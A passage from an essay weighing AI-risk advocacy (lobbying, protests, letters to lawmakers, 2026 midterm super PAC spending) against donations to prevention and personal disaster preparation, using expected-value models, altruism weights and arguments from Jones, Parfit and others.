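ControlAI also briefs lawmakers directly, but experiments on similar work by lobbyists are discouraging. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) worked with three lobbyists, who gave randomly chosen state legislators expert information about pending bills. In four experiments, this had no significant effect on whether legislators cosponsored the bills or supported them on social media. However, the lobbyists met legislators only once or twice, and the conventional view is that lobbying works through long relationships. A briefing on an unfamiliar danger might also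 change more minds than one on an ordinary bill.

These null results are a reason not to judge a briefing campaign by how many meetings it holds or how many lawmakers sign its statement. Lawmakers who were already worried are more likely to agree to a meeting and to sign afterwards. An organization without time to brief every lawmaker could choose at random whom to brief first, then compare what those lawmakers say and how they vote with the words and votes of those not yet briefed.

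### Protests

Protests are largest where people already support the cause, so a shift in votes after a big march doesn't show that the march caused it. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative US movement, held more than 500 rallies with 440,000 to 810,000 protesters in total. Rain kept people at home in some counties but not others. After allowing for how often it rains in each place, the researchers could treat that day's weather as random.

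The share of the population that voted Republican in the 2010 House elections averaged about 15%, and was 1.04 percentage points higher in counties without rain. If rain affected votes only by reducing attendance, each additional protester produced about 12 additional Republican votes. Votes for Democrats barely changed, which suggests that the rallies mostly brought out new voters. Members of Congress whose districts had large protests also voted more conservatively afterwards.

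At twelve votes per protester, 440,000 protesters would account for more than 5 million votes, which is a lot for one day of rallies. Madestam and colleagues think people met at the rallies and then kept organising, and a dry day in 2009 did roughly double local attendance at the next year's rallies. But good weather may also have produced better rallies and more press coverage, in which case the figure of 12 overstates the effect of each extra protester.

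A critical review of protest research considered only natural experiments of this kind and found five. Three, on the Tea Party rallies, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970, found that peaceful protests helped their cause. A fourth found that violent protests in the 1960s backfired with white voters. The reviewer set aside the fifth, on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, because rain a month before the protests seemed to affect votes almost as much as rain during them.

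Taken together, the three peaceful cases gave a gain of about 1.6 percentage points in votes or public support. If there were three unpublished studies that found no effect, this estimate would fall to 0.8 points. The reviewer is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. They also disclose that they would have preferred to find that protests work, and that in 2024 they donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI.

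The Earth Day study comes closest to showing that protests reduced a physical harm. Places where it rained on Earth Day had more birth defects about a decade later, which fits the idea that the demonstrations led to less pollution. The evidence from climate protests is weaker. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites a finding that US states with more climate protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007. The fund pays for climate protests, and states that were already cutting emissions may have had more people willing to protest.

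The protests in the natural experiments were all large, nationwide and American, and their demands weren't far from mainstream opinion, so they are poor evidence about a few dozen people outside an AI company's office asking it to stop. A big national march for AI regulation would be much more similar to the protests studied.

### Campaign groups, votes and conversations

A donation to a campaign group can pay for organisers who persuade many other people to contact lawmakers. If volunteers' time is counted as a cost, *Writing Your Representatives* puts the median cost of changing the outcome of one vote at $440,000 in Michigan, $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress, where the range is $4 million to $500 million. These figures describe the average effect of small contributions, so spending that much would not guarantee that a law passes.

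At $1.2 million per microdoom, spending $58 million on other AI safety work would avert about 48 microdooms, or lower the probability of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. A changed vote in Congress would have to lower it by the same amount to do as much good. A strong federal law could plausibly achieve that, but the $58 million figure depends on the results from New Hampshire and Michigan applying to AI.

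*Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, describes an experiment that the UK's main anti-Brexit campaign ran with 119,362 supporters in 2019. The experiment tested whether mass emails led supporters to write to their MPs about an issue that was already very prominent, but not whether the MPs changed their votes.

Voting works by changing who makes the laws. One vote alters the result only if the race would otherwise be tied or the voter's candidate would lose by one vote. If the margin in a close race is equally likely to be anything up to 10,000 votes either way, the chance that one vote matters is about 1 in 20,000. In a safe seat the chance is practically zero, but a vote in the primary may matter more, since the primary decides who will hold the seat. Even if one vote decides the race, the winner is only one lawmaker among hundreds.

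The value of a conversation depends on what the other person does next. Madestam and colleagues think the Tea Party's views spread through personal contact in small groups, because the rallies' effects stayed local. This evidence is indirect, since they didn't test conversations separately. Still, persuading a friend to write to a lawmaker should be worth about as much as writing one letter oneself, and more than sending the same lawmaker a fifth letter.

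### The 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on US elections, fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman |
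| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

Leading the Future has the better record, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. If a candidate already has a 98% chance of winning, a donation can raise that chance by at most two percentage points. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

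The two networks spent more on a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June than on any other race. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, although he might have lost by more without it.

The industry won the race, but the race also mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Brockman's decision is better evidence that pressure works than most election results, because the employees had direct influence over him. Few people outside OpenAI have that kind of influence.

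The AI super PACs made their biggest general election bet in South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Her defeat doesn't show that voters punished her for the industry's support, even though two-thirds of voters nationally thought AI would do more harm than good. Democrats did very well everywhere, so she might have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI. In Texas, Elon Musk spent about $224 million and lost nearly every statewide race (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

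The evidence is too weak to give campaigners much credit for the public's mood about AI, which NDTV Profit links to a backlash against data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which shows that voters can influence AI policy. But these votes will do little to reduce the risk of extinction if companies build the data centres elsewhere.

Public First helped elect two architects of major state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. They could be more useful in Congress than members with no interest in AI. The RAISE Act and other state laws passed, but that doesn't show that public pressure was responsible. Stronger evidence would be legislators who changed their position after hearing from constituents, or a difference in legislators' votes between districts with and without a campaign.

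Campaign spending didn't reliably win politicians' loyalty either. Leading the Future's super PAC spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that the PAC's funders oppose. A candidate whom safety advocates support could likewise take positions they oppose.

### How advocacy can fail or backfire

Opponents can cancel a small campaign's effect by spending more, and their donations may also get them more meetings with officials. Kalla and Broockman's *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns* reports a randomised experiment in which contributing increased access, though the experiment did not measure votes. Even equal spending would favour the opponents of regulation, because a federal law has to pass both the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential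 veto. Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could block it.

Money may matter less than people think. *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that neither lobbying expenditure nor political donations predicted who won, but it also questioned this result, suggesting that opposing sides might cancel each other out. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI much more than they fear pro-AI spending. That's plausible while AI is unpopular, but voters may lose interest before Congress passes anything.

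A second danger is that campaigners help pass a weak law that prevents a stronger one. If the light-touch federal law that Leading the Future wants overrode stricter state rules, people who had written to Congress asking for "AI regulation" might have made things worse. Even a well-designed bill could lose its most important parts as its sponsors sought 60 votes in the Senate. Letters that name the provisions the writer wants to keep are less likely to have this effect.

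Some campaigners reply that waiting for an ideal law is riskier. One donor argued in 2024 that if dangerous AI might arrive within a few years, there isn't time to write carefully balanced rules. The donor wouldn't accept even one extra percentage point of extinction risk for better-designed regulation, reasoning that rules that damage the economy aren't 1% as bad as extinction. This is a good argument for acting before the details are perfect, but a much weaker one for a law that does almost nothing and leaves lawmakers feeling they have dealt with the problem.

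Clumsy campaigning can also discredit the cause. The 1960s evidence suggests that violence does this, and the survey of state legislators suggests that mass messages about obscure issues can annoy them. The donor thinks policy groups have worried too much about sounding strange, because polls show the public accepts talk of extinction more readily than these groups predicted. Being too tactful can also let a warning be misunderstood. When Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman about the "existence of humanity" at a 2023 hearing and suggested that Altman might have meant jobs, Altman didn't correct him.

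### Why donors disagree about PauseAI

PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Donors who think AI is dangerous disagree about whether to support this.

Critics of a pause argue that a less careful company or country would take the lead, that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and that a ban might be almost impossible to lift. They also worry about a *hardware overhang*, in which computer chips keep improving during a pause and AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Many prefer to cooperate with AI companies and build political connections quietly.

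The donor answers that China was behind and seemed less interested in a race, that researchers could learn nearly as much from somewhat weaker models, and that a pause would reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement. The first answer depends on a 2024 judgement about China and needs regular checking. The donor was 85% confident that it was better to support slowing down. If a mistaken pause would do as much harm as a good one would do good, the 15% chance of being wrong reduces the expected benefit by 30%.

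The same donor calculated that policy work was about three times as cost-effective as technical research. Under somewhat more pessimistic assumptions about research, policy work was over a thousand times as cost-effective. Research became the better choice if there was a roughly even chance of making AI safe without government action. The donor said the numbers were made up and had decided to fund policy before doing the calculation. It is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions the choice depends on than for deciding between the two.

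Better research on protests could show whether loud demands make a pause in AI development more likely, but not whether a pause would be good. A donor who thinks a pause would be harmful has no reason to fund PauseAI, however effective its protests are.

### What ten hours of contacting lawmakers might achieve

A Michigan resident with ten hours to spend on a state AI safety bill could write 30 personal letters at 20 minutes each. But they have only one state representative and one state senator, and 15 letters to each from the same person wouldn't have the effect of letters from 15 constituents. They could instead write one letter to each legislator and spend the remaining time asking other Michigan residents to write. If it takes 20 minutes to find each person who agrees, this also produces 30 letters, though the 28 other people spend about nine hours in total writing theirs.

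The chance per message comes from *Writing Your Representatives*, and the other inputs are illustrative.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that one message changes the vote outcome | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 6,200 |
| Share of this effect that remains for an AI bill | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the bill then becomes law and stays in force | 10% | 30% | 60% |
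| Microdooms averted by the law | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **Microdooms averted by ten hours** | 0.0000002 | 0.0005 | 0.15 |
| **Expected lives saved** | 0.002 | 4 | 1,200 |

By the middle estimate, the ten hours do about as much good as a $635 donation, or roughly $64 an hour, if averting one microdoom costs $1.2 million. The low and high estimates are unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the true value could easily be a hundred times higher or lower than the middle estimate.

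Writing to Congress about a federal bill takes about 130 times as many messages per changed outcome. With the other inputs unchanged, a federal law would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.13 percentage points (1,300 microdooms) to make the ten hours equally valuable. The comparison is closer for Californians, because changing an outcome in California takes about a nineteenth as much effort as in Congress, and *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that the state's rules matter at least a tenth as much as federal ones.

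The least certain part of this estimate is the number of microdooms that the law averts. At least two experiments have tested whether messages change votes, but the 10 microdooms in the middle column is a guess. If the law averts only 0.1, the ten hours save an expected 0.04 lives. If there's also a 30% chance that the law does as much harm as it would otherwise do good, perhaps by blocking a stronger law, the expected number falls to about 0.02. The first of the ten hours is therefore best spent reading the bill, or a careful analysis of it, to see what it would stop an AI company from doing.

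## Comparing preparation and prevention in one calculation

The value of a statistical life, which justified a $300 kit for one person, can also justify enormous public spending on prevention. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Jones admits that nobody knows whether that was the right amount, but it shows that a country will pay a lot to avoid deaths. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year.

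### What a whole country should pay

Jones imagines a population in which everyone spends the same share of their income, s, on lowering the risk of extinction and consumes the rest. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is spending on prevention divided by spending on everything else. For a rough answer, Jones uses these inputs:

- an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that if everyone spends 1% more, the risk falls by 0.01% of its current level;
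- a 1% risk of extinction over the next two decades;
- a life worth 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by the average American's $56,000 a year.

The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. In dollars, raising everyone's payment by 1% cuts the 1% risk by 0.01% of itself, or one in a million. That is a micromort for each person, worth $10 to them, so the increase is worthwhile as long as it costs each of them less than $10. It does until they are each paying $1,000, or 1.8% of $56,000.

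In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows, and some of the risk cannot be removed. Jones's baseline has a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
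|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people, as many as are alive today, also count | 29.5% |

All the rows except the last ignore future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, counting only people now alive. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In January 2026 he described 1% as a minimum, which for the US would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

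The baseline is so far above 1.8% mainly because Jones assumes money reduces the risk much more effectively than the rough calculation does. At the 15.8% optimum, spending 1% more cuts the risk by 0.275% of its level, over 27 times the effect in the rough calculation. Nobody has measured either figure. Gans, an economist who wrote about the paper, thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he's right, extra money has almost no effect on the risk. Many safety researchers would disagree, but the model can't be used to settle the argument because it takes the effectiveness of money as an input.

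In a third of the simulations, where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it, the best amount to spend was nothing. With Jones's other baseline inputs, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about a quarter of a percent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2050 at 0.03% and the median domain expert put it at 1.1%, according to *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*. The experts' figure would justify spending several percent of GDP, while the superforecasters' is too low to justify any spending.

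### A government's case for paying

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the method US agencies apply to road safety. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion and, they think, lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

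Their calculation has four steps:

1. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, because the world has fewer than 9 billion people. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
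4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think their inputs are too cautious, and with inputs they consider more realistic, they get benefits of over 20 times the cost. But the 0.1-point figure is their own judgement. Only up to $10 billion of the package is for AI, so the result applies more to preparing for pandemics than to funding AI safety. A package can also pass this test as a whole even if some of its parts would fail it.

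The US passes the test partly because it is large and rich. A country that had a fifth of the population and valued each life a fifth as highly would get about $26 billion of benefit, so it wouldn't pay $400 billion for the same package. Several such countries could still gain by sharing the cost.

### Whether extinction is just a very large number of deaths

Both calculations treat extinction as the sum of billions of individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) objects that this may not match what societies are willing to pay. Lashkari raises the same question in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*

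Chevalier tests the idea on asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that US work on deflecting them, at a generous cost of $3 billion, lowered the chance of losing the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. Among 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved, at roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable figure from Jones is $7.5 million. Yet asteroid defence is popular. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't do it.

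This is good evidence that governments won't spend what Jones recommends without a lot of pressure, but weaker evidence that extinction matters less than he assumes. Chevalier suggests other explanations for the low spending, including that people find tiny probabilities hard to judge and that countries hope others will pay. Her calculation counts only American lives, so the US is spending too little by its usual standards even if it ignores people in other countries.

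*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* describes another weakness of the value of a statistical life. The figure comes from choices about small risks, and people would probably pay far more per unit of risk to avoid a high chance of death. They also can't pay more than they have. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk is worth $1 million, which most people could never raise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, avoids the problem by comparing a safe world with a richer one that carries that 10% risk. It finds that consumption in the safe world would have to be at least 70% lower, every year, before the two were equally good. So the case for large public spending doesn't depend on applying the $10 million figure to large risks.

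### Why a selfish person still wouldn't pay

Jones's formula assumes that everyone pays together. A person who pays alone bears the whole cost but gets only one person's share of the benefit. Averting one microdoom lowers each person's risk of death by one micromort, so its value depends on how many people's lives the payer counts. The table values every life at $10 million, though many governments use a lower figure.

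| Whose lives the payer counts | Value of averting one microdoom |
|---|---|
| Their own | $10 |
| A household of four | $40 |
| 340 million Americans | $3.4 billion |
| 8.2 billion people | $82 billion |

If averting a microdoom costs $1.2 million, it's an excellent purchase for the US government, but a selfish American would be paying 120,000 times what it's worth to them.

The same American could reasonably vote for a tax to fund Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost each person about $1,200 and give them about $2,000 of benefit. But if one person sent in $1,200 voluntarily and nobody else did, they would get a benefit worth less than a thousandth of a cent. If everybody else was already paying, they would get almost the full $2,000 without contributing, so in both cases they are better off keeping the money.

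Economists call this *free riding*. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people won't contribute to their group's common interests unless the group is small or they have some other incentive, such as coercion or a special reward. Elinor Ostrom notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who keeps polluting because their own pollution is too small for anyone to notice, and governments pass laws against pollution for this reason.

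Governments and companies have the same incentive on a larger scale. In *The economics of human extinction*, a 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister Andrew Leigh points out that each government has reason to hope others will pay for AI safeguards. Jones describes AI companies as in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, although they would all be safer if they all slowed down. (Leigh gives Jones's baseline as "above 8 per cent", but that is Jones's simulation average, and the baseline is nearly twice as high.)

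In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished *self-insurance*, which makes a loss smaller if it happens, from *self-protection*, which makes the loss less likely. A fire extinguisher limits the damage from a fire, and safe wiring makes a fire less likely. The homeowner benefits from both, so they should keep spending on each until another dollar would avoid less than a dollar of expected loss. Storing food for a catastrophe is self-insurance, and it benefits the person who pays for it. Preventing the catastrophe is self-protection, but despite the name, it protects 8.2 billion people at one person's expense.

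Advocacy also invites free riding, because someone who writes letters in favour of a tax spends their own time on a law that would protect everyone. The middle estimate for ten hours of contacting Michigan lawmakers was 0.0005 microdooms, which is worth half a cent to the person contacting them.

### How much a stranger's life has to count

Few people are completely selfish. An *altruism weight* is how much someone values a stranger's life as a fraction of their own, and it makes it possible to put a kit and a donation on the same scale. All the inputs here are illustrative:

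- a $300 kit averts 0.00005 expected deaths, all of them the buyer's own;
- averting one microdoom costs $1.2 million, so a $300 donation lowers the probability of extinction by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰;
- among 8.2 billion people, that averts about two expected deaths (2.05, to be exact).

The donation averts about 41,000 times as many expected deaths as the kit, so the two options are equally good for someone with an altruism weight of 1 in 41,000. Anyone who values strangers more than that should prefer the donation. If the donation is a thousand times less effective than estimated, the break-even weight rises to 1 in 41.

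Both estimates could be far off. The next table shows the weight at which the options tie under the low, original and high estimates of the kit's value.

| Cost of averting one microdoom | Kit averts 0.5 micromorts | Kit averts 50 micromorts | Kit averts 1,250 micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $267,000 | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 184,000 | 1 in 7,400 |
| $1.2 million | 1 in 4.1 million | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 1,640 |
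| $1.2 billion | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 1.6 |

Most people don't know their altruism weight, but their donations can help them estimate it. If someone values their own life at $10 million and gives $5,000 to a charity that saves one life for that amount, their weight is at least 1 in 2,000. That person should prefer the $300 donation to the kit if the cost per microdoom is $1.2 million, but should prefer the kit if the cost is $1.2 billion.

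At $1.2 billion, though, a global health charity is a better place to donate than AI safety. The same $300 given to a charity that saves a life for $5,000 averts 0.06 expected deaths, about 29 times as many as the AI safety donation. The kit is still the better purchase at a weight of 1 in 2,000, because the charity beats it only at weights above 1 in 1,200. But someone who already owns a kit, cares about strangers and is very pessimistic about prevention has good reason to fund global health and little reason to buy more supplies.

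The comparison leaves out some of prevention's benefits. Work that makes extinction less likely may also prevent survivable catastrophes, and it would benefit future generations too. The comparison also leaves out the chance that the donation does harm. If that chance is 30% and the harm would be as large as the benefit, the point where the two options tie moves from 1 in 41,000 to about 1 in 16,000.

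### Voting for other people's benefit

Voting raises the same puzzle. One vote almost never decides an election, so a selfish person has little reason to spend an hour on it. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argue that voting can still be rational for people who care about others. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people. These two effects roughly cancel out, so a vote doesn't lose value as the country grows for someone who cares about everyone in it.

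Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off on average. The vote is worth a thousandth of a cent to the voter, but $3,000 to everyone together. If the voter values a dollar for a stranger as much as a cent for themselves, the vote is worth $30 to them, which would pay for an hour of their time.

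Steelman argues the opposite in *The Paradox of Voting*. Since one vote almost certainly won't affect anyone's well-being, he says, people would do better to spend the hour volunteering or seeing friends. The premise is true, but it doesn't show that the vote has no expected value. Steelman's reasoning would also mean that nobody has a reason to buy a respirator, since it almost certainly won't save their life. His advice about volunteering is stronger because it compares voting with another use of the hour. Which is better depends on the election and the volunteer work.

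The parallel with donations is imperfect because polls and past results provide a decent estimate of the chance that one vote matters, whereas the chance that a donation prevents extinction depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan show why a tiny chance of helping a huge number of people can be worth paying for, but a donor still has to estimate that chance.

### Parfit on small effects

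In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore an effect because it is very small or very unlikely. He granted that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but asked whether a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people. The engineer's risk amounts to one expected death, and most people would want the engineer to take it seriously.

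In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water. They can pour their water into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. One pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. If all the donors kept their water for that reason, the men would get nothing. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people, even if none of them could ever perceive those effects.

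The $300 donation has effects of a similar size. It lowers each person's risk of death by 0.00025 micromorts, about the risk of driving 90 metres. Nobody would pay for such a small reduction in their own risk, but across 8.2 billion people it prevents two deaths in expectation.

Parfit's argument is a good reply to the free rider who says that one contribution is too small to matter, but it doesn't show that every contribution helps. If the water cart is already full, another pint just spills. Similarly, a donation may achieve little if a foundation would have paid for the project anyway. The argument also gives a purely selfish person no reason to donate, because it applies only to people who already care about strangers.

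### What people owe their families

An altruism weight treats caring for one's children as a preference, but many people consider it a duty. Parents are responsible for children who can't protect themselves, and if they don't buy a mask that fits their daughter, probably nobody else will. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. Williams thought the man would have "one thought too many" if he had to work out whether morality allowed him to choose her.

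The calculation can include a parent's partiality toward their child. Suppose a parent can spend $300 on a kit that averts 50 micromorts for their child, or donate it. If donations avert one microdoom per $1.2 million, the parent should choose the kit if they value their child's life more than 41,000 times as much as a stranger's. If donations are a thousand times less effective, that threshold falls to 41 times. Many loving parents would reject the first ratio but accept the second.

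But it may be wrong to treat a duty as a weight at all. A parent who feeds their own child doesn't first compare the cost of dinner with what the money could do for strangers. On this view, parents owe their children reasonable protection whatever else the money could achieve. That is a strong case for buying a mask, a week of water and any essential medicine, which cost little and which a child could badly need. The case for a $200,000 bunker is much weaker, because duties to family have limits, and most people don't think parents neglect a child by not buying every possible reduction in risk.

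One person's contribution to prevention also protects their family, but far too little to replace a kit. The donation lowers a child's risk by 0.00025 micromorts, compared with 50 for the kit.

### Spending where the next dollar does most

So far the comparison has been between one kit and one donation, but most people can afford some of both. They should put each dollar where it does the most good by their own values. If x is spending on preparation and y is spending on prevention, the best split satisfies

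benefit of the next dollar of x = w × benefit to others of the next dollar of y

where w is the altruism weight. If the left side is larger, moving a dollar from prevention to preparation is an improvement, and if the right side is larger, moving a dollar the other way is. This is the rule of *equal marginal returns*.

The returns to preparation fall quickly because the cheapest measures remove most of the risk a household can reduce. The table divides the kit into two parts and adds larger purchases. The risk reductions are illustrative, and each row shows only the cost and protection it adds.

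| Purchase | Cost | Micromorts removed | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator and filters | $120 | 30 | $2.50 |
| Stored food and water | $180 | 20 | $1.11 |
| Three months of supplies | $1,700 | 20 | $0.12 |
| Private bunker | $200,000 | 1,600 | $0.08 |

The return on each dollar given to prevention barely falls as one person gives more, because a few thousand dollars is tiny compared with what the field spends. At $1.2 million per microdoom, each dollar donated is worth about $68,000 × w to the donor, where w is the donor's altruism weight. With a weight of 1 in 50,000, that is $1.37. This person should buy the respirator, which returns $2.50 per dollar, and then give the rest of the budget to prevention. Someone with a weight of 1 in 50 who thinks prevention is a thousand times less effective gets the same answer.

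Someone who cares at least a little about strangers and thinks prevention has some effect can usually start with cheap preparation and put most of what remains into prevention. In both cases, the donation is a much better use of money than the three months of supplies or the bunker.

For more altruistic people who accept the $1.2 million estimate, the formula ranks prevention above even the respirator. At a weight of 1 in 2,000, a dollar of prevention is worth $34 to them, almost 14 times the return on a respirator. Taken literally, the formula also implies that they should give up restaurant meals, holidays and most other spending before they buy a respirator, but hardly anyone lives like that. Most people who donate decide how much to give and spend the rest on themselves, so they can buy the respirator with money they would have spent on something like a restaurant meal, without reducing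 their donation. At a return of $2.50 per dollar, it's a better purchase than most of what they buy. The duty to protect one's family also supports buying the respirator first.

### When the order changes

More preparation is worthwhile for people who face unusually high risks. If someone needs daily medicine and an extra month's supply costs $50 and removes 100 micromorts (illustrative figures again), it returns $20 per dollar. That is a better return than the respirator gives, and better than a donation for anyone with an altruism weight below about 1 in 3,400.

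The same is true when a survivable catastrophe is about to happen. The figure of 50 micromorts for the kit was based on a 2% chance of a severe pandemic. Once the pandemic has started, the kit removes 2,500 micromorts and is worth $25,000 to its owner, if it's still possible to buy one. It is then as valuable as the $300 donation at a weight of about 1 in 820. By then, a donation meant to prevent that pandemic would be too late.

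Prevention can also be worth less than preparation because it is unlikely to work. If a donor thinks a project is at least as likely to do harm as to do an equal amount of good, no altruism weight makes it worth funding. The donor should then look for a better project or another cause before spending the money on a larger stockpile.

In other cases prevention should come first. Someone who still has a good respirator from the last pandemic gets much less from buying another. Someone who thinks nearly all the risk is of extinction gains little from supplies beyond those they would want for an ordinary power cut.

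The order can also change for time, even when it doesn't for money. Suppose an experienced research manager averts 9.6 microdooms over a ten-year career, which is about 0.02 microdooms, or roughly 160 expected deaths, per working week. Spending a week learning to purify water and fit masks would take far more away from prevention than buying the supplies if it replaced that work, but nothing if it replaced a holiday. The manager could buy a mask and some tinned food in an evening and skip the rest, while someone with no similar opportunity to work on prevention could reasonably spend the whole week preparing.

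## When expected value is a poor guide

At $1.2 million per microdoom, a $300 donation saves two lives in expectation, but it does so by having about a one in 4 billion chance of saving everyone and otherwise saving nobody.

The choice is starker with $10,000. A global health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save two people, which we treat as certain for simplicity. The same money spent on prevention has a 1 in 120 million chance of saving everyone, or 68 lives in expectation. Even if those figures are right, someone could reasonably hesitate to give up two lives for a chance that small.

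### Pascal's mugging

Nick Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) describes an extreme version of the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds money worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there's a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true, so he can expect to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one. By expected value, he should hand over the wallet.

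In Pascal's mugging, the mugger wins because he can promise any reward he likes. If Pascal becomes a thousand times more doubtful, the mugger can promise a million times as much. A donor who counts only people now alive is in a better position, because the number of lives at stake can't exceed the world's current population. The donor's tiny probability of making a difference also comes from estimates of what research costs and achieves, which are weak but better evidence than a stranger's claim to have magic powers.

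### Three ways out, each with a cost

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem can arise without a mugger. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

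Any way of ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of three features:

- *fanaticism*, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness: however good a certain outcome is, and however tiny a probability is, some finite payoff is so large that the tiny chance of it is better;
- *timidity*: in some cases, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability;
- *non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

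The proof uses the devil's method, starting with a guaranteed payoff and repeatedly trading a slightly lower probability for a larger payoff until the probability is tiny. Unless timidity is true, each trade is an improvement if the payoff increases enough. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is therefore better than the guaranteed payoff, which is what fanaticism claims.

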